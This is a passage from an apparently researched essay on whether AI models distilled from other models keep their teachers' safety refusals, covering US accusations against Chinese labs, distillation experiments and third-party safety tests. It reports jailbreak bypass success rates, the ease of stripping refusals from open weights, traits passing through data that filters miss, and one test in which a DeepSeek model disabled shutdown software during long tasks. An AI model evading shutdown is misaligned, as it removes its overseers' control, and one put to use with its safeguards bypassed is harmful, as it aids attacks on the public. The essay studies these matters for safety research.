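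The accusations contain even less evidence about the other two routes, relabelled licences and public datasets with forgotten origins. The evidence for those routes comes from the supply-chain studies by Jewitt, Hong and their colleagues, who mostly found poor record-keeping.

### The replies

China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the US accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

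Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private, if the account one US official familiar with the exchange gave Reuters is accurate. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned them that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. According to the official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but committed to nothing specific.

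The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February post when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press about the advisory. Missing a reporter's deadline isn't an admission. DeepSeek's closest thing to a specific reply is the statement in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately include OpenAI models' answers. The agencies contradict this by claiming that DeepSeek ran an organised campaign, but they have published nothing that would let a reader judge which account is right.

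### How much did distillation contribute?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

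The agencies infer their view from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can spend heavily on something that contributes only modestly to its products, and DeepSeek has published a detailed account of how it trained R1 with a method that relied on reinforcement learning. Still, a company is unlikely to maintain access to millions of exchanges without expecting some benefit, and DeepSeek's own experiments showed that a small model can gain a lot from a strong teacher.

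Benchmark trends don't resolve the disagreement. SCSP's companion page shows approximate scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025, with several of the alleged campaigns under way, the gap had widened to about 9 points. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, the model that Moonshot allegedly distilled to train K3.

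The gap widened during 2025, which would be surprising if distillation were nearly the whole explanation, though it might have widened further without distillation. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering gains are real and that the scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed outputs and one without, but only the accused companies could run it.

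## Does a student learn to refuse from its teacher's answers?

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for refusals, using open models they can train and test themselves. In most experiments with ordinary distillation, students gave more unsafe answers after one hop than before it. This happened even when most of the teacher's replies were refusals. Distillation can also make a student safer, but mainly when researchers design the teacher, the data or the loss for that purpose.

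### Three sources of refusals

A student's refusals can come from its own earlier safety training, from refusals in the teacher's replies, or from safety training that developers add after distillation. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled Qwen models, for example, so any caution they had on release came from Qwen's weights or from DeepSeek's training samples.

A finished student's refusals may come from its training before distillation, from refusals in the distillation data, or from later safety training. To separate these sources, researchers have to test the student before distillation, know whether the data contained refusals, and keep any later safety training the same across the models they compare.

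Harmless training data, such as mathematics problems, contains no refusals for the student to copy, although a teacher may pass on some traits through seemingly unrelated data. Training on such data can still weaken the student's existing refusals, because it changes weights that also produce them. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, explain that developers usually add safety training late, with a fairly small dataset that changes the weights only modestly, so later training on an unrelated task can overwrite it. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model ordinary safety training, then trained it on school-level word problems, which raised its average attack success rate on four tests by 11.58 percentage points.

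A small model of refusal from Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, helps to show what can go wrong. Let $R$ be the probability that an AI model answers a harmless request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a harmful one. With $\text{logit}(u) = \ln[u/(1-u)]$, the logarithm of the odds, they define two quantities:

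$$K = \text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S), \qquad B = \text{logit}(R) - \text{logit}(S)$$

$K$ measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and $B$ measures its overall tendency to answer. Suppose a student answers 95% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones. If training on harmless answers adds 1.5 to its log-odds of answering any request, it will answer 98.8% of the harmless requests and 33% of the harmful ones. Its attack success rate has more than tripled although $K$ hasn't changed, and a developer who tested only its usefulness would see an improvement.

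### A medical student

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) distilled Meditron-7B, a medical language model, into Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta. They trained the Llama model on 25,000 of Meditron's replies to ordinary medical questions. These replies were harmless and included no refusals. They then used a safety classifier to rate how the teacher, the student and the original Llama model responded to 50 handwritten prompts about medical harm. They also ran a larger test with 5,000 prompts generated by another model.

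| Model | Unsafe replies to 50 prompts | Unsafe replies to 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 33 (66%) | 48.88% |
| Llama 3 8B before distillation | 23 (46%) | 47.66% |
| Llama 3 8B after distillation | 43 (86%) | 65.28% |

With only fifty prompts, the student's 86% is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of about 74% to 93%. The comparison with the teacher is firmer because both models received the same prompts. The classifier judged the two models' replies differently on ten prompts, and the totals imply that the student's reply was the unsafe one every time. If each model had been equally likely to give the unsafe reply, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 500 tests. The larger test also shows a rise, but a smaller one. Its prompts are rewordings of a much smaller set, so its results are less independent than their number suggests.

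A student trained on 5,000 examples from the teacher gave unsafe replies to 76% of the handwritten prompts, and one trained on 10,000 gave them to 86%. It seems fairly clear that the training changed the student's behaviour.

The experiment gives much less evidence about whether safety can pass from teacher to student. Meditron gave unsafe replies to two-thirds of the handwritten prompts, so it had little safe behaviour to pass on. Its refusal figures are also hard to interpret. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron failed to refuse only 14% of the prompts, so at least 52% of its replies must have counted as both unsafe and refusals. They may have counted a warning as a refusal even when harmful detail followed it.

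The untouched Llama model already failed to refuse 78% of the prompts, so training could remove few refusals. It gave unsafe replies to only 46% of them, however. Some of the rise to 86% may have come from the student learning to give direct medical answers where the untouched model's replies were too vague or irrelevant to count as unsafe.

Jahan and Sun conclude that skill transfers while safety doesn't, but their evidence that skill transfers is weak. They compared the wording and meaning of replies to harmless questions and did not report the student's accuracy on medical exams. On one common similarity score, the student was closer to the unmodified Llama model (0.54) than to its teacher, Meditron (0.42), and the unmodified model was closer to Meditron (0.50) than the student was. In their discussion, they give 0.54 as the student's similarity to Meditron, apparently by mistake.

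They also didn't train a student on human-written answers to the same questions, so it's hard to know whether Meditron's replies had any special effect or whether any large set of medical answers would have done the same.

### The format of the training prompts

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with students that already refused most harmful requests on most of the tests. In each of three model families, a larger model taught a smaller one to follow harmless general instructions. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities as well as from reference answers.

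Budathoki and colleagues varied the prompt template, the format that wraps each request. A chat template adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers trained some students with these markers and others on plain text, then tested them all in the chat format. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
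|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AdvBench | 2.98% | 3.07% | 4.99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 4.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | AdvBench | 0% | 1.06% | 5.87% |
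| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

The chat template produced the higher rate in all nine rows. It also produced the best instruction-following scores, so the students that followed instructions best also lost the most caution. The benchmark that revealed the damage varied by model. The Llama student showed almost no problem on AdvBench, but its attack success rate more than tripled on HarmBench. For Gemma, the large rise was on SORRY-Bench.

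Budathoki and colleagues also trained students on the reference answers alone, which could have shown how much the teacher contributed. Some of those results seem to be written as fractions in a table of percentages, so a comparison would be unreliable.

The Llama student's 29.81% on HarmBench after plain-text training looks unstable. When half the training examples used the chat template, the rate fell to 23.06%, although more use of the template was supposed to do more damage. Without the start- and end-of-turn markers in the test prompts, the plain-text student's rate was 17.50%, close to the untouched model's 16.38%. The evidence for damage from the chat template is stronger.

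Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the format in which the student sees its training prompts, but another of their experiments better fits the explanation that the damage depends on whether the student and teacher use the same format. When only one of them used the chat template, the Llama student's HarmBench rate stayed between 11% and 14%. The large rises occurred when both used chat or both used plain text. A mismatch might protect refusals, or it might just make the teacher's probabilities less useful, so that the student learns less of everything. Instruction-following scores for the mismatched students would help distinguish these possibilities, but the comparison covers only safety.

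### What changes inside the student

The same researchers looked for a change in how the students represent harmful requests. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging these over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones gives two points, and the line between them is the refusal direction:

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

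Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for each kind of prompt, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. Budathoki and colleagues then measured whether this direction had changed during distillation and how far apart the two kinds of prompt still were along it. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction didn't change.

After distillation with the chat template, the similarity to the original direction was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. With plain text, it was at least 0.97 for all three. The chat template also reduced the distance between harmful and harmless prompts by 52% for Gemma, 30% for Qwen and 9% for Llama. In Yi and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a fall in $K$ than a rise in $B$, since the students seem to have become worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

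The internal change tracks behaviour only loosely, though. Llama had the largest rise on HarmBench but the smallest internal change. After plain-text training, its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were slightly further apart than before, yet its HarmBench rate had more than doubled. The harmless prompts also came from Dolly, the dataset used for distillation, so some of the shift may reflect the students' familiarity with their training prompts.

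### When the teacher's data is full of refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training students on a teacher's refusals, rather than on harmless data, keeps them safe. The teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and three students trained on its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. GPT-4o then judged each student's replies to 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of these prompts.

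| Student | Unsafe before distillation | Unsafe after all replies | Unsafe after simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

All three students became less safe and less like their teacher. Llama's rise was too small to distinguish from chance, but Gemma's and Qwen's persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when they trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, and three larger students of 12 to 14 billion parameters became less safe too.

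Zhang and colleagues think the form of o1-mini's replies was part of the problem. Another model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but discuss something close to harm. The boundary replies included careful handling of risky role-play, controversial history, and multiple-choice questions with both safe and unsafe options. A small student may learn to engage with such prompts without learning to stop at the right point, which a capable teacher can do.

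Removing the boundary replies made all three students safer. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they were before distillation, but Gemma was still more than twice as unsafe as it had been. This is good evidence that a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's replies. It doesn't prove that the boundary replies made the students less safe, because removing them also made the dataset much smaller. A fair control would have removed the same number of replies at random.

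The simple refusals also lowered accuracy on school-level word problems. Llama's fell from 70.43% to 61.49%, and the other two students lost about four or five points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students copied the wording of refusals without the reasoning behind them. They also cite a concurrent study that found greater damage when students learned from a teacher's full probabilities, so a richer training signal doesn't necessarily preserve more caution.

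*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives some support to the idea of shallow copying. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student of R1, the paper finds that the decision to refuse can depend on the first sentence of the model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision develops more gradually. The paper offers distillation as one possible reason for this difference, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

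Some safety behaviours deteriorate more than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text 20.28% of the time, against 17.72% for the others, but their stereotyping rate was 10.50%, against 4.91%. A developer who measured only toxicity could wrongly conclude that distillation had preserved safety.

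### Distilling safety on purpose

The more successful methods often let the student write its own replies during training. The teacher then supplies its probabilities for each next token, which is known as on-policy distillation. For a reply $\hat{y}$ written by the student, with $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's as before, the loss that Shang and colleagues use is essentially:

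$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}\right]$$

The loss is large where the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. If the student starts to answer a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities can correct it at that point. Training on a stored file of the teacher's replies can't do this, because the file doesn't contain the student's mistakes.

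The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had made its original training data safer by rewriting risky web pages or turning them into refusals. Shang and colleagues distilled it into a standard model of the same size, then gave that student ordinary safety training. When they later trained the student on harmless mathematics, its attack success rate rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had received only the ordinary safety training. The student therefore gained some of the teacher's robustness, and it averaged 48.20% on general ability tests, against the teacher's 27.42%.

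Training a student on SafeLM's own replies was less effective than the method that uses the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and it could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did. Outsiders usually can't get those probabilities, so they can't use the better method.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the student. This teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student then wrote replies to 100 harmful prompts and learned from the teacher's probabilities for 50 tokens closely linked to refusing. The table gives average attack success rates on seven tests. Its last column is the transfer ratio, the share of the change in the teacher's behaviour that reappeared in the student.

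| Model | Before | Teacher (steered copy) | Student after distillation | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.07% | 0.91% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 0.00% | 1.48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% | 0.00% | 4.06% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% | 0.00% | 3.54% | 6% |

General ability never fell by as much as a point, and it rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between teacher and student remained large for the Llama models, even though each pair began with identical weights. Closing it completely would make the student refuse harmless requests as well. Li and colleagues also note that their method works only if the model can already refuse. It strengthens a student's earlier safety training, so it would do little for a student that never had any.

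A model that learns safety from another model often loses some ability. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training one of R1's distilled students on safety data from Qwen3-1.7B lowered its average rate of harmful replies by 14.3 points. In the other direction, training Qwen3-1.7B on data from an R1 student lowered its reasoning performance by 22.6 points. On-policy training seems to reduce this loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports fewer harmful replies and fewer needless refusals, and its students kept more of their reasoning ability than students that imitated finished answers.

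### Teaching the reasons for a refusal

In deliberative alignment, the teacher gives reasons as well as refusals. It receives a prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning before it replies. Researchers discard unsafe examples, remove the policy from the prompts, and train the student on the reasoning and the reply. They hope the student will learn to recall and apply the policy without seeing it.

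In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers wrote safer replies but didn't consistently produce safer students. The gap between teacher and student persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning. When the smallest teacher taught a 14-billion-parameter student, the student's scores on general ability tests fell by roughly half.

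Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. Many students that had failed on a single try gave a safe reply more than half the time, so they had evidently learned something about refusing but applied it unreliably. Their unsafe replies tended to resemble the behaviour of their starting models in both token probabilities and activations. Choosing whichever of the eight replies least resembled the starting model cut attack success rates by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three tests, but it also lowered scores on two ability tests by 7.6% and 11.4%.

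Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the starting model. That seems plausible, but the pattern could have another cause. The starting models didn't reason about safety policies, so any reply that does will look unlike theirs, and such replies are more often safe. Either way, a student's starting weights can contribute unsafe behaviour as well as refusals, and distillation removes neither completely.

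### What a second hop would add

One step of ordinary distillation doesn't reliably give a student its teacher's refusals. Training on harmless data tends to weaken the refusals the student already had, though training on simple refusals can strengthen them, at least in some models. The student's starting behaviour seems to matter about as much as how cautious its teacher is.

None of these experiments followed one teacher's refusals over two hops, so for now the effect of another hop has to be inferred. Most of the teacher models Pathmanathan and Huang used were students of R1, so their own students were two hops from it, but the safety training came from policies added at the second hop.

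Suppose models B and C start as copies of the same safety-trained model, which has an attack success rate of 12%. Training on harmless data raises B's rate to 40%, as it did for the Llama student on HarmBench. If C then learns from B's harmless answers in the same way, its rate should also end up near 40%, but not much higher, because C's weights never went through B's training. If C's developers started from B's weights instead, C would begin at 40% and could get worse. C could also get worse if B's replies included answers to harmful requests, as in the toy case with the filtered refusals.

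When the data does include refusals, Yi and colleagues' theory predicts what happens over many hops. Let $r_n$ be the share of harmful requests that generation $n$ refuses. Let $a$ be the chance that a student refuses a request that its teacher refused, and $b$ the chance that it refuses one that its teacher answered. Then:

$$r_{n+1} = b + (a - b)\,r_n$$

If every student starts from the same state, $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, and the chain's refusal rate settles at $r_* = b/(1 - a + b)$, which doesn't depend on the first teacher's refusal rate. In the invented examples below, a refusal by the teacher multiplies the student's odds of refusing by four, and an answer divides them by four.

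| Each student's own starting refusal rate | First teacher's rate | After one hop | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 10% | 54% | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 20% | 98% | 49% | 28% | 18% | 11% |

The starting model's level of caution eventually outweighs the first teacher's, whether that teacher was more cautious or more permissive. The first teacher's influence shrinks by more than half at each distillation step.

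The prediction changes if each student starts as a reduced copy of its own teacher. With the same strength of teaching, Yi and colleagues' formula implies that losing more than 37.5% of the teacher's tendencies at each hop would eventually leave models unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the last model would refuse half of each. In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the theory to reach a similar conclusion, that repeated distillation destroys the ability to tell these requests apart if the students are too small.

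These predictions are untested. Both papers check the relation between $R$ and $S$ against published refusal data, but those data come from models at different refusal thresholds, not from chains. The theory also leaves out the damage that training can do. If we treat every reply that wasn't unsafe as a refusal, Gemma began at 95% and learned from a teacher at about 97%. With the same factor of four, the theory predicts that Gemma would end at about 98%, but it ended at 78% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

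The theory is therefore more useful for showing why the starting model matters than for predicting refusal rates. Qwen2.5-3B, the last model in the mathematics chain from R1, started with little safety training and learned from answers that contained no refusals, so it would need safety training after distillation to refuse dependably.

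## Are released models said to be distilled less safe than their teachers?

A company can add safety training after distillation, so a student model that loses its refusals in the laboratory doesn't show how a finished product will behave. Anthropic nevertheless claimed in its February 2026 post that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build against bioweapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, argued on the same day that distilled models learn "little, if any, of the safety training of their source models".

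Neither organisation published a safety test of a distilled model. The evidence Anthropic did publish is about the queries sent to Claude.

A student can't inherit the outside classifiers that provide part of Claude's protection, just as it can't inherit DeepSeek's filter. But a student that inherited no safeguards could still be safe if its developers trained it well themselves. Tests of released models can show whether they did.

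### Tests of the accused companies' models

The newest models usually refuse plain requests for harmful help. In November 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety group, asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). A simple bypass raised the rate to as much as 99.4%.

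AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found similarly mixed results in October. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down during long tasks. This failure differs from answering a harmful question, and nothing in the result connects it to a teacher model.

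In July, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the earlier Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, and how safe it looks depends on the test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

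The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's result probably differs from the result of CAISI's 30-request test because a technical task can be written without mentioning a harmful purpose.

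DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved much like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it blocked every direct harmful request in May, but bypasses succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. They used DeepSeek's own paid service, so any filter running there would have contributed to the refusals. They gave no figures for American models under the same attacks, so the test can't show whether V4 Pro's safeguards are easier to bypass than those of its alleged teachers.

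CAISI did make that comparison for older models. In September 2025, it reported that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested the original R1 with 50 jailbreak prompts and it blocked none, according to Fortune (2025).

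DeepSeek's own tests give less one-sided results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that without its filter, R1 has a rate of unsafe replies similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the filter, its rate is similar to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So even on one test, whether R1 is less safe than an American model depends on which model it is compared with and whether the filter is on.

### DeepSeek's official students

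Outsiders can't confirm what Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 learned from Claude. The six models DeepSeek officially distilled from R1 are better evidence because their teacher is known. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest of the six with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. The table gives safety rates, so higher is better.

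| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student of R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 prompts that break safety policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| 377 cyberattack requests | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| 500 attempts to abuse a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| 200 phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests, although the drop on cyberattack requests was small enough to be chance. It was less safe than R1 on two tests and safer on one. When it attempted phishing, it was slightly more persuasive than Llama but less persuasive than R1. On a five-point scale, the student scored 1.96, Llama 1.61 and R1 2.89.

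Zhou and colleagues suggest that R1 had too little safety training and that fine-tuning may have damaged Llama's. The policy test points towards damage from fine-tuning, because R1 and Llama were almost equally safe on it and the student was less safe than both. However, most of the student's training samples came from a version of R1 that had not yet been trained with a safety reward, and that version might have scored lower than the R1 in the table.

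A Chinese-language test gave a different result for the same student. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom, 2025) compared all six students with the Instruct versions of the same models, which Alibaba and Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

| Model | Refusals, Instruct version | Refusals, student of R1 | Harmful replies, Instruct version | Harmful replies, student of R1 |
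|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.96% | 58.96% | 15.77% | 7.13% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.15% | 60.48% | 7.13% | 3.02% |
| Llama 8B | 60.69% | 59.40% | 3.67% | 3.02% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.93% | 59.40% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.71% | 62.85% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| Llama 70B | 52.48% | 55.08% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

On average, the students refused 1.29 points less often but gave 2.45 points fewer harmful replies. The Llama 70B student refused more often than Llama here and gave half as many harmful replies, although it had done worse than Llama on every English test. The China Unicom researchers suggest that the Chinese examples in R1's training samples helped the smaller Llama student, and the same could be true of the larger one.

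However, four of the six students scored lower than the Instruct versions on multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and all six did worse on discrimination.

Only the Llama 70B row compares the same model before and after distillation. According to DeepSeek's release notes, the other five students started from the plain pretrained versions, so their rows compare a distilled model with an Instruct model built from the same pretrained model. These five students refused nearly as often as the Instruct versions, although DeepSeek gave them no separate safety training. Training on R1's samples may therefore have made them somewhat more cautious, but measuring how much would require testing the pretrained models.

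### What else could explain a gap

A developer's own safety training can make a large difference. The China Unicom researchers trained R1 and its students on about 50,000 additional safety examples and reasoning problems. Refusals rose by 18.39 points and harmful replies fell by 1.45 points, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. A distilled model may therefore have weak safeguards simply because its developer didn't do this training.

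DeepSeek's record over time is also evidence against the idea that distillation alone determines how safe a model is. R1 blocked none of Cisco's prompts in January 2025, and V4 Pro blocked all of FAR.AI's direct requests 16 months later. Over the same period, American companies reported ever larger distillation campaigns. The two tests used different prompts, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these results. But DeepSeek could evidently train a model to refuse direct requests, whatever it was distilling.

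Filters make the comparisons with American models harder to interpret. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the external filters that public users get, and GLM-5.2 without any. This is a sensible way to compare what users can obtain, but it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would be less cautious than Claude if neither had filters.

CAISI measured the abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using versions without those filters. Running the refusal tests on the same versions would give a fairer comparison. That comparison would be especially relevant because US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling those two models.

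The 2025 gap between 94% and 8% may be harder to attribute to filters, because CAISI's American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the tests as running on local weights, which can't be true of closed models such as GPT-5 but could be true of gpt-oss. If the 8% figure includes gpt-oss, a model without an outside filter also resisted the jailbreak.

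The same model can also give different results on different services. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter and reasoning on, and on another company's servers with no filter and reasoning off. The refusal rate on Moonshot's service partly reflects the filter, but comparing the two set-ups doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the reasoning setting also changed. Anyone can also modify open weights and host the result under the original name. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the official weights of GLM-5.2 and running them on its own servers.

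Some evaluations don't cover refusals. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking mainly measured ability. The Kimi report also covered political censorship, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. An American teacher probably wasn't the main source of that difference, so a student can apparently acquire restrictions that don't come from its teacher.

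### The comparison that would isolate distillation

To find out how much distillation affected safety, a developer would have to fine-tune several copies of the same model, including one on the teacher's replies and another on human-written answers to the same prompts. The second copy would show how much of any loss of safety comes from fine-tuning itself.

Suppose the untouched model answers 10% of harmful requests, the version trained on human answers 27%, and the distilled version 30%. Of the distilled version's 20-point rise, 17 points would come from fine-tuning in general and 3 from using the teacher's text. The developer would then give every version the same safety training and test them again without filters. If all of them fell to 2%, the test would have detected no lasting effect from distillation.

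Nobody has published such a comparison for the accused companies' main models.

### Whether the dangerous ability transferred too

A missing refusal does little harm if the model can't do what the user asks. A student that attempts an exploit and fails is less dangerous than one that succeeds, so evaluators have to judge ability and refusals together.

Kimi K3 had few effective safeguards against cyber misuse in the UK AISI and CAISI tests, but it was much less capable of cyberattacks than the best American models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on 41 exploit-development tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could be dangerous to small, poorly defended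 networks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Claude's classifiers block advanced offensive-cyber queries, so a dataset of Claude's replies would contain few good examples for K3 to learn from. If so, Claude's safeguards partly worked, even though K3 didn't inherit them, by keeping dangerous material out of K3's training data. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put little effort into training it to write exploits.

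Research suggests that even a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can raise another model's harmful ability, so blocking dangerous replies may not prevent this. Open models have also moved closer to the frontier in cyber skills. UK AISI found that, on narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. These comparisons show that the models have the ability, but not how much of it came from distillation.

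### Removing refusals without a teacher

Even if GLM-5.2 had inherited all of Claude's refusals, someone who downloaded it could remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Struppek and colleagues add that a developer can't patch copies of an open model after release, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a weakness for all its users.

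This greatly weakens the argument that distillation is dangerous because refusals are lost, at least for open models and skilled users. Refusals still matter for the many people who use a model without modifying it, including those who would misuse it if that took no effort. They matter more in closed models, because users can't alter the weights.

Anthropic's concern about armies and intelligence services depends even less on refusals. A government with its own copy of a model could remove any refusals that got in its way, and a government that works with the developer might never encounter them. Distillation is dangerous in those cases because it may give the government a capable model sooner.

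## Can a teacher's hidden traits pass through an intermediate model?

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires one of its teacher's traits from data that don't show the trait, such as lists of numbers. Filtering the teacher's replies can miss such traits because a filter removes only what it can recognise. If these traits can also pass through an intermediate model, a weakness in model A's refusals could reach model C even though every reply in both training sets looks harmless.

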